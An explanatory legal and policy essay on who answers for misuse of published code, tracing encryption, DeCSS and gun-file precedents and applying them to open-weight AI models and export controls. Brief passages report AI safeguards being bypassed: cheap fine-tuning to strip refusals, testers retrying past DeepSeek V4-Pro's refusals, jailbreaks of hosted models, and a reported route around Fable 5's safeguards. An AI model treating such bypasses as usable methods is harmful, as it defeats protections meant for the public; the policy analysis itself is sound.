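# Who answers for misuse of published code: software precedents and open-weight AI models

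## Published software, its authors and the question of misuse

In August 2000 a federal court in New York barred the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS, a short program that removes the encryption from DVDs. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. The film studios had sued the publisher for distributing the program, not for copying any films.

Since the 1990s, disputes over encryption, video downloaders, cryptocurrency mixers (programs that hide the trail of a payment) and hacking tools have raised the question of when someone who publishes a general-purpose tool is answerable for what strangers do with it. The same question now arises for AI models that anyone can download. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that the restrictions being proposed are now broader. Governments once considered banning narrow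 categories of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. Some AI proposals would in practice rule out the open release of the most capable models.

### What a maintainer controls

Dual-use software, which includes a great deal of ordinary software, has substantial lawful uses but can also be used to cause harm or break the law. A program that recovers a forgotten password can also open a stolen laptop, and an encrypted messenger protects a journalist's source as well as a drug dealer's supplier. Reading the code will not usually distinguish the lawful use from the unlawful one, because the program performs the same operations in both. The uses differ in who runs the program, on whose machine and with whose permission.

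A maintainer is a person or group that writes, updates and publishes a software project, often without pay. Publishing usually means putting the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a public repository on a site such as GitHub. The maintainer keeps control of the repository and can fix bugs, issue new versions, rewrite the description or take the page down. Outsiders may propose changes, called pull requests, and the maintainer decides whether to merge them. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of chipmakers Intel and AMD, which regularly contribute code to the Linux operating system so that it runs well on their hardware.

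None of that affects the copies other people already have. Someone who dislikes a change can keep the old version or start a fork, a separate project that begins from the existing code. The maintainer of an ordinary downloadable program has no list of its users and cannot see what they do with it or stop them. Some programs report back to their authors or depend on a server that the author runs. This gives the author more power, but a user who has the source code can often remove those parts.

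Copyright law gives the creator of a program exclusive rights to copy and change it, and an open-source licence grants everyone most of those rights in advance. Nobel and colleagues arrange the licences along a range. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and Apache licences, require little more than credit to the original project. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Some companies publish code under "source-available" terms, which let people read it but restrict changes or commercial use.

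Open-source licences deliberately do not restrict what people use the software for. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, rules out terms that discriminate by user or purpose, so an author cannot forbid misuse in the licence and still call the software open source. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 model does not meet this definition, as Nobel and colleagues showed in 2024, because it excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and lists forbidden uses.

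The licence waives only the author's copyright claims, so a person who commits fraud with an open-source program has still committed fraud. The licence also cannot settle whether the author shares the blame, since the victim never agreed to its terms.

### Weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

A language model converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To train the model, the developer runs a huge number of examples through it and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to the target. If *x* is the input and *w* the weights, the model computes *f*(*x*, *w*). The code for *f* is comparatively short, and what the model has learned is stored in *w*.

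With hosted access, the developer keeps *w* on machines it controls. Users send *x* through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another) and receive the answer. In an open-weight release, the developer, here called the releaser, publishes *w* itself, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. The Chinese company Moonshot did both in turn with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that on 23 October 2026 the model was available only through hosted access, and that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that date. During those twelve days it could have closed an abuser's account, but after the release anyone with enough computing power could run the model without an account.

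"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many releases described as open withhold the training data or the full code. Users can alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that a developer who has released a model's weights can neither rescind access nor moderate use, and that people who have the file can pass it on even if a distribution site such as Hugging Face removes it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator to receive takedown requests.

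Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, and it takes far less data, skill and computing power than training from scratch. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to an outside company. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests is stored in its weights, where more training can overwrite it. Nobel and colleagues put the 2024 cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something else.

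Other safeguards are not part of the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, classifiers that screen requests, and bans on particular users as measures that need control over access. AISI's testers got past occasional refusals from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro by trying again a few times. Hosted models can be abused too. NTIA notes that users can "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, or sometimes fine-tune them through an API. But a host that notices the abuse can respond for all users on the same day.

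### How far open-weight models trail

How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open-weight model trailed the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index that compares models from different years. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

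The lag grows each day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Raschka's figures show no steady trend across releases: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. The research group Epoch AI separately measured an average gap in general capability of four months for the first part of 2026.

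In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found that the top open-weight model on their cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, and 171 for the best closed models by October. They add that some scores are based on only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

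In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so it is hard to say whether the gap has widened since the summer. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026, and that jump may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

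Even a model half a year behind can do serious work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders also routinely work out what a fix repairs. AISI treats the lag as a few months for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities circulate without the same safeguards. The lag does not measure marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

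### The kinds of responsibility

Governments, injured parties and companies have used several bodies of law to try to hold authors responsible for published tools. These laws differ most in whether someone must misuse the tool before its author can be liable.

| Means | What triggers it | Must misuse come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | Publishing or exporting without a permit that the state requires | No |
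| Ban on a class of tool | Making or distributing a tool with a forbidden function | No |
| Criminal liability for one's own act | Conduct that itself meets the definition of a crime, usually with a guilty state of mind | Depends on the crime |
| Secondary liability | Helping or encouraging a wrong that another person commits | Usually yes |
| Negligence and product liability | Carelessness, or a defect in a product, that causes harm | Harm must come first, through misuse or otherwise |
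| Private rules set by hosts | Breach of a platform's terms, as the platform reads them | No |

Licensing and tool bans let a regulator act before anyone is harmed, but they are hard on developers of dual-use software, for whom a lawful purpose may be no defence. Secondary liability requires a wrong by someone else, and the dispute is then about how closely the author was connected to that wrong. Negligence depends on the author's conduct, whereas strict product liability makes a maker pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable care.

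The consequences differ too. In a criminal case the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, at least in the United States and Britain, and the author may go to prison. In a civil case the injured party sues, normally for money or for an order to stop, and has to meet a lower standard of proof. A hosting platform can delete a project without a prosecutor or a judge, but only from its own site.

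### Intent, knowledge and negligence

Much of the argument in these disputes is about the author's state of mind. One example is a programmer who publishes a tool for recovering lost passwords.

Intent means acting in order to bring about a result. The programmer has intent if he posts the tool with a guide to breaking into a former partner's phone because he wants readers to do that. Knowledge means being aware of a fact or a practically certain result, without necessarily wanting it. The programmer has knowledge if a user writes that he is about to raid his employer's payroll and needs the latest version, and the programmer sends it without caring whether the raid happens. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position, and it requires neither intent nor knowledge. The programmer is negligent if he forgets to switch off a test feature and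 the tool posts every recovered password on a public web page.

Knowledge is the difficult element for dual-use software. Nearly every maintainer of a popular tool knows that some strangers will abuse it, but very few know who will, when or against whom. If general awareness were enough for liability, hardly anyone could safely publish a password tool. But if liability required detailed knowledge of a particular crime, an author could avoid it by taking care never to find out. Courts and legislatures have required different degrees of knowledge for different offences.

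### Precedent and analogy

A precedent is a court's decision on a point of law that later courts follow when the same point comes up. Which courts must follow it depends on which court made it. The trial judge's ruling against *2600* bound the parties to the case but no other judge. Federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont must follow the appeals court's 2001 decision on the points of law that decided the case. A federal judge in California may find that decision persuasive but is free to disagree, and a German court has no duty to consider it. Many disputes over published code set no precedent because they end in a settlement, a dropped charge or a platform reversing its decision.

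The DeCSS decision applied a statute against tools for bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a general-purpose language model is not ordinarily such a tool. A plaintiff who cited the decision against someone who released model weights would have to argue that publishing weights is like publishing DeCSS in the respect that matters, and a judge could reject that comparison. Nobel and colleagues distrust the most common analogy, between open AI and open-source software, because policy on open-source software developed around one component, the source code, while an AI system also depends on data, weights and computing hardware, much of which a few large companies control.

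## Export licences, from PGP to model weights

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and sending it abroad without a licence was a crime, even if the recipient was harmless. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China both tried to extend export licensing to AI models.

### How an export control reaches software

Governments control exports by publishing lists of items, each described by technical features such as the length of an encryption key. Anyone sending a listed item abroad must get a licence unless an exception applies. The United States keeps two such lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and military equipment. The Commerce Department's list covers dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Many dual-use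 entries, including one for intrusion software, come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states to coordinate their lists.

Sending a controlled file to another country is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The encryption rules that Commerce adopted in 1996 also treated putting a program on a website as an export unless the author took precautions to block foreign downloads.

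An exporter who sends a program abroad without a required licence is liable even if the recipient is a hospital that uses it only to protect patient records. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose civil fines without proving that the exporter knew a licence was required.

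Most open-source authors never have to think about export licences, because section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published information. Unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public with no restriction on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough, though for years encryption was the main exception.

### The PGP investigation

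Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the first version of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in June 1991. It gave people with a home computer a kind of encryption that had mostly belonged to governments and large companies. A bill then before the Senate urged makers of communications equipment to keep messages readable to the authorities, and Zimmermann wanted the program in circulation before any such law passed. Friends posted it to American bulletin boards and Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and copies soon turned up overseas.

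In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, an offence that then carried up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors in northern California took the matter to a grand jury. Zimmermann said he had not sent PGP to anybody abroad, so the prosecutors would have had to prove that giving a program to people who posted it on an American network amounted to exporting it.

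In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book, *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The State Department had already told the engineer Phil Karn that it did not control the export of a printed book of encryption code, but that a disk holding the same code was a munition. Anyone abroad could therefore lawfully buy the book, scan it and compile the program. Volunteers in Europe did this in 1997 with a later version, which ran to more than 6,000 printed pages.

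On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors announced, without explanation, that they would bring no charges against Zimmermann. No court had ruled, so the case is not a precedent on whether posting code counts as exporting it. He had spent three years under threat of indictment and had relied on a defence fund to help pay his lawyers.

### The rules of 1996 and 2000

President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list in November 1996, and Commerce issued rules six weeks later. Encryption software in electronic form still needed an export licence, even if its author had already published it, and Commerce continued to treat code printed in a book differently.

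For commercial products, the rules depended on key length. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about a trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Companies could export 40-bit products after a single review. They could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover users' keys. The French researcher Damien Doligez had already shown how little protection 40 bits gave when he found a 40-bit key in eight days in 1995, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

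Software companies complained that they were losing sales, and Daniel Bernstein, Karn and Peter Junger sued, arguing that source code is protected speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave way on most points. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Anyone could post public encryption source code without a review if they emailed the government a copy or the web address.

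Since March 2021, publicly available source code for standard encryption has needed neither a licence nor an email notice. An author must still notify the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published. These rules are binding American law, but they are regulations, so the Commerce Department can change them. In 2020 it removed certain files for making guns from the exclusion for published information, so posting them online can require a licence, although posting most other software does not.

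### What weakened encryption cost

In the 1990s, American companies could comply with export controls simply by selling foreigners products with weaker encryption. Web servers everywhere came to support both strong and "export-grade" encryption so that they could serve either kind of browser. After 2000 nobody needed the weak form, but many servers continued to support it.

In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, the French computing institute, and Microsoft disclosed FREAK, an attack on RSA encryption. An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Export rules had limited *N* to 512 bits. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server answers with a 512-bit key, and a browser with a particular bug accepts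 it. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger factored such a number in about seven and a half hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so factoring one number could let an attacker decrypt many connections.

Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA on the day of the disclosure. The share was 26.3% for all secure web servers and 9.6% for those at the million most popular domains. These servers were open to the attack, but it could succeed only if the browser was also vulnerable and the attacker was on the network between the two.

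Two months later, Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a related attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). In this exchange, two computers agree on a secret using a shared prime *p*, and an attacker who sees *g<sup>x</sup>* mod *p* must find *x* to break it. Most of that work depends only on *p*, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preparation for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack initially worked against 8.4% of the top million domains and 3.4% of sites with trusted certificates. Unlike FREAK, which depended on bugs in particular browsers, Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself.

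American servers were among those exposed, along with the Americans who used them. The controls had aimed to keep strong encryption away from foreigners.

### Did the controls fail?

The main argument that export controls failed is that encryption spread easily despite them. PGP reached other countries within weeks of its release, and those countries had their own cryptographers, so a criminal or spy who wanted strong encryption in 1995 could get it. In 1999, Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms.

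Defenders of the export controls had a more modest goal, which the US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described as delaying the spread and use of strong encryption. The controls did better by that measure. From the mid-1990s until 2000, the ordinary international edition of the Netscape browser used weak 40-bit encryption, and most people never looked for anything else. An intelligence agency that reads traffic in bulk benefits from weak defaults even if its most careful targets avoid them.

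It is hard to say how much export law delayed the adoption of strong encryption, because there were other obstacles. RSA was under patent in the United States until September 2000, strong encryption was slow on the computers of the day, and the software was difficult to use. When Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP in 1999, only a third of them managed it. The controls seem to have failed to stop determined users but slowed adoption by everyone else. That result is useful to a government that wants to keep ordinary traffic readable, but poor for one that wants to stop terrorists or AI-assisted attacks, where the main worry is determined attackers.

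### The 2025 control on closed weights

The first American export control aimed at model weights was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule created an entry, 4E091, for the closed weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It excluded published weights because BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them currently outweighed the risks. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a licence would protect little that foreigners could not already download.

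*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open AI development outside the system. That is true, but the exemption followed the logic of section 734.7, and controlling weights that anyone could already download would have hindered only the people who obeyed the rule.

The rule never took practical effect, because BIS announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Lawyers describe its formal status differently. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a policy of non-enforcement, while other lawyers treat the rule as gone. Either way, no company now needs a licence just because its model passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

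### The directive of June 12, 2026

A year later the same administration imposed a much less targeted control. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both were hosted models whose weights Anthropic had never published. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

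Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it maintained that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. A later company statement, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers.

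Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown explains that the letter relied on two provisions. A section of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

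The larger difficulty was whether anything had been exported at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay published later that month, explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, while someone who uses Fable receives only answers, never the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS had stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It had also told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In the 2009 opinion, quoted in Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS reasoned that access alone "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology".

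One possible answer for Commerce was distillation, the practice of training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. If users can extract a model's capabilities by asking enough questions, giving them access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay rejects this by analogy with compiled software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the EAR expressly excludes compiled code from its definition of a deemed export. The comparison is fair, although distillation is probably easier at scale. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that particular answers could instead count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. Commerce's letter did not make that argument, since it named the models themselves and identified no such item.

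Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked authority over remote access by foreign persons. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to such access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover it.

The Harvard essay argues less convincingly that the published-information exclusion is a "plausible out" for Anthropic because the models were widely disseminated. The public could use Fable under Anthropic's terms but could not copy the model or pass it on. The exclusion is a far better fit for someone who posts a model's weights than for a company that sells access.

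Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. One obstacle is that ECRA exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary statutory review of agency action. A law review article by Cremean (2026) concludes that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. A claim that the department exceeded its statutory authority is among the few challenges still available.

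On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026) that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The episode lasted 18 days and set no judicial precedent, but it leaves a record of what the department believed it could do.

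### Where export controls can still reach

Khawam returned to the directive in September. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that a model or its user cannot easily go around, and there are few of them for open weights.

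Before publication, the developer holds the only copies of the weights, and a licence requirement can work as it does for any other technology. The Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreign person the weights themselves is probably a release. After publication, the exclusion for published material takes the file out of the EAR, and in practice a licence requirement has no one to apply to. For example, a researcher in Lagos who downloads a copy from a researcher in Lyon exports nothing from the United States.

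Hardware is harder to copy than model weights, so export controls on advanced chips still affect who can run the largest models and how many copies they can run. A model with two trillion parameters stored at four bits each takes up about a terabyte of memory, far more than a laptop has. These controls become less effective as people produce smaller versions of the models, and they do little to stop a foreign user who rents chips lawfully.

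Controls could also apply to hosting and cloud companies. MacCarthy, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), argues that a ban on dangerous models could reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would leave such models as hard for ordinary firms to use as other goods on the dark web. This would be a domestic ban imposed after a failed safety assessment, and it would need different legal authority from an export licence. Critics reply that bad actors abroad would download the file anyway. Both can be right, as they were about PGP, because a ban could keep a model out of most offices without keeping it from a capable criminal group.

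American export law is weakest against models that come from elsewhere, because the EAR governs technology leaving the United States and an American who downloads Chinese weights is bringing technology in. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. A listing restricts what others may send to a company, but it does not by itself forbid anyone to use a model the company has already given away.

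### China's draft catalogue

Beijing controls the other side of that trade and has gone further than Washington. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, issued with the science ministry). *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that under the draft, China could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's most sensitive national data.

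The Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson promised that companies wanting to open-source a listed technology would get automatic licences, issued more or less on filing, according to Xie and Huang in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Foreign use through an API, a website or an app would not count as an export of the model. BIS held the same position on hosted access for years, and Commerce dropped it for 18 days in June.

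Part of the Chinese system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, a duty that will last until a final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, which appears to cover a new open-weight release. Companies must name the recipient on the form, and although a public download has no named recipient, they have evidently found a way to complete it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, saying that both companies had registered and received permission to open-source their models. Neither company immediately confirmed it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the duty began.

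Public comments closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. The United States has no export control on published weights either. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, but MacCarthy describes a successful industry campaign against the idea, led by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms. China's registration duty is therefore the only export measure in force that appears to apply to a new open-weight release, and so far it has been more a filing requirement than a barrier.

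### What a licence would mean for a releaser

On the usual reading of section 734.7, an American who publishes model weights today needs no export licence, whatever others later do with the model. But Commerce could remove large models from the exclusion by regulation, as it did with gun files, or send a developer an "is informed" letter shortly before a planned release. It is an open question whether such a letter could lawfully stop the developer from publishing, and the PGP investigation ended without resolving the closest equivalent question.

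Timing would matter far more to a developer releasing weights than it did to Anthropic, which shut off two models in an evening and began restoring them within three weeks. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator would have to decide before release, based on tests and forecasts. A large laboratory can wait for that decision, but a university group or a small company might instead publish a model just under the threshold, much as browser makers once shipped 40-bit keys. A smaller model does not expose its users as a weak key did, so such a rule would do less damage than export-grade encryption. But size is a poor guide to danger. Under the Chinese draft, a model with 1.9 trillion parameters would escape the size test however well it wrote malware. The ministry would have to restrict it under another provision, such as the limit on models with world-leading capabilities or the outright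 ban, reported by Xie and Huang, on exporting AI technology for generating malicious code.

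## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

Bernstein, Karn and Junger based their lawsuits against the encryption controls on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress and the states from abridging freedom of speech. A publisher can invoke the amendment against an export rule, a criminal statute or a court order, but not against a private company such as GitHub.

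### The steps of the defence

A court first decides whether the First Amendment applies, a question lawyers call coverage. The amendment covers a pamphlet but not a car engine, even though a mechanic could learn a lot from the engine. With software, the court must decide whether the code communicates something to a person or only makes a machine work.

If the First Amendment covers the code, the level of scrutiny a court applies depends on the government's reason for restricting it. A law that targets a message, such as a ban on posters criticising the mayor, faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. A law with another aim, such as a ban on all posters that block drivers' view of a junction, faces intermediate scrutiny. The usual intermediate test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which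 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The government must have the power to pass the law, and the law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law may restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

A rule that requires people to get permission before they publish is also a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. Courts are especially suspicious of such a rule if an official can refuse permission for almost any reason.

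### The rulings of 1996 to 2001

In March 1996, Karn lost his challenge to the State Department's classification of his disk of encryption source code as a munition (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He applied the *O'Brien* test because the government wanted to keep foreign targets' messages readable, not to suppress any idea on the disk. Karn objected that the same algorithms were already available abroad, but Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to review it. The export rules changed while Karn was appealing, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back, leaving only Richey's opinion, which does not bind other judges.

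As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the source code, for instructions in English and even for his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper in 1995. A trial judge ruled for Bernstein. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed by two votes to one.

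The Ninth Circuit majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The majority considered Snuffle's source code expressive because cryptographers write such code for one another to read. A computer can run source code only after a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, known as object code. The majority took no position on whether object code is speech.

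Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Froomkin noted in an update to *Statement on the Bernstein decision* (1999) that the opinion was no longer law. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

Junger, a professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The judges chose intermediate scrutiny for the export rules Junger challenged, but sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met that standard. The opinion still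 binds federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS and distinguished code by its audience. It said that commands to a computer are never speech, code addressed to an ordinary user may or may not be, and code that one programmer shows another is speech. It included object code in the last category because some programmers can understand it. The court still upheld the order against DeCSS under intermediate scrutiny. The statute restricted the program because it could decrypt discs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it.

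### Why "code is speech" overstates the cases

*Junger* and *Corley* are still good law in their own circuits, and both treat some code as speech, but neither struck down a restriction. *Bernstein* is the only appellate opinion that did, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew it. Programmers and campaigners often summarise this history as "code is speech", which leaves out these outcomes.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes a much narrower lesson from *Bernstein*, that code can be speech but is not speech simply because it is code. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, that if conveying information about itself were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. By that standard, handing someone a padlock would be speech because it is the best way to explain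 how the padlock works, and robbing a bank would be speech because it is an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

A publisher may gain little even when a court accepts that code is speech. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the security researcher Matthew Green and an engineer challenged the copyright statute that the studios had used against DeCSS. The government conceded that writing code is speech, but the appeals court in Washington refused to block the statute because it targeted the breaking of technical locks rather than anything the code expressed.

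### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns, such as the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who lacks a gun manufacturer's licence. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued.

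The Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which binds federal trial judges in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a publisher must show that the particular use being restricted communicates ideas. Purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether code is protected, a court should consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to musical scores because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing.

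The judges did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed listed file formats in its complaint without explaining which files could drive a printer or what they conveyed. Some of the files were plain text about gun laws, which the statute does not restrict. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing details, but it declined.

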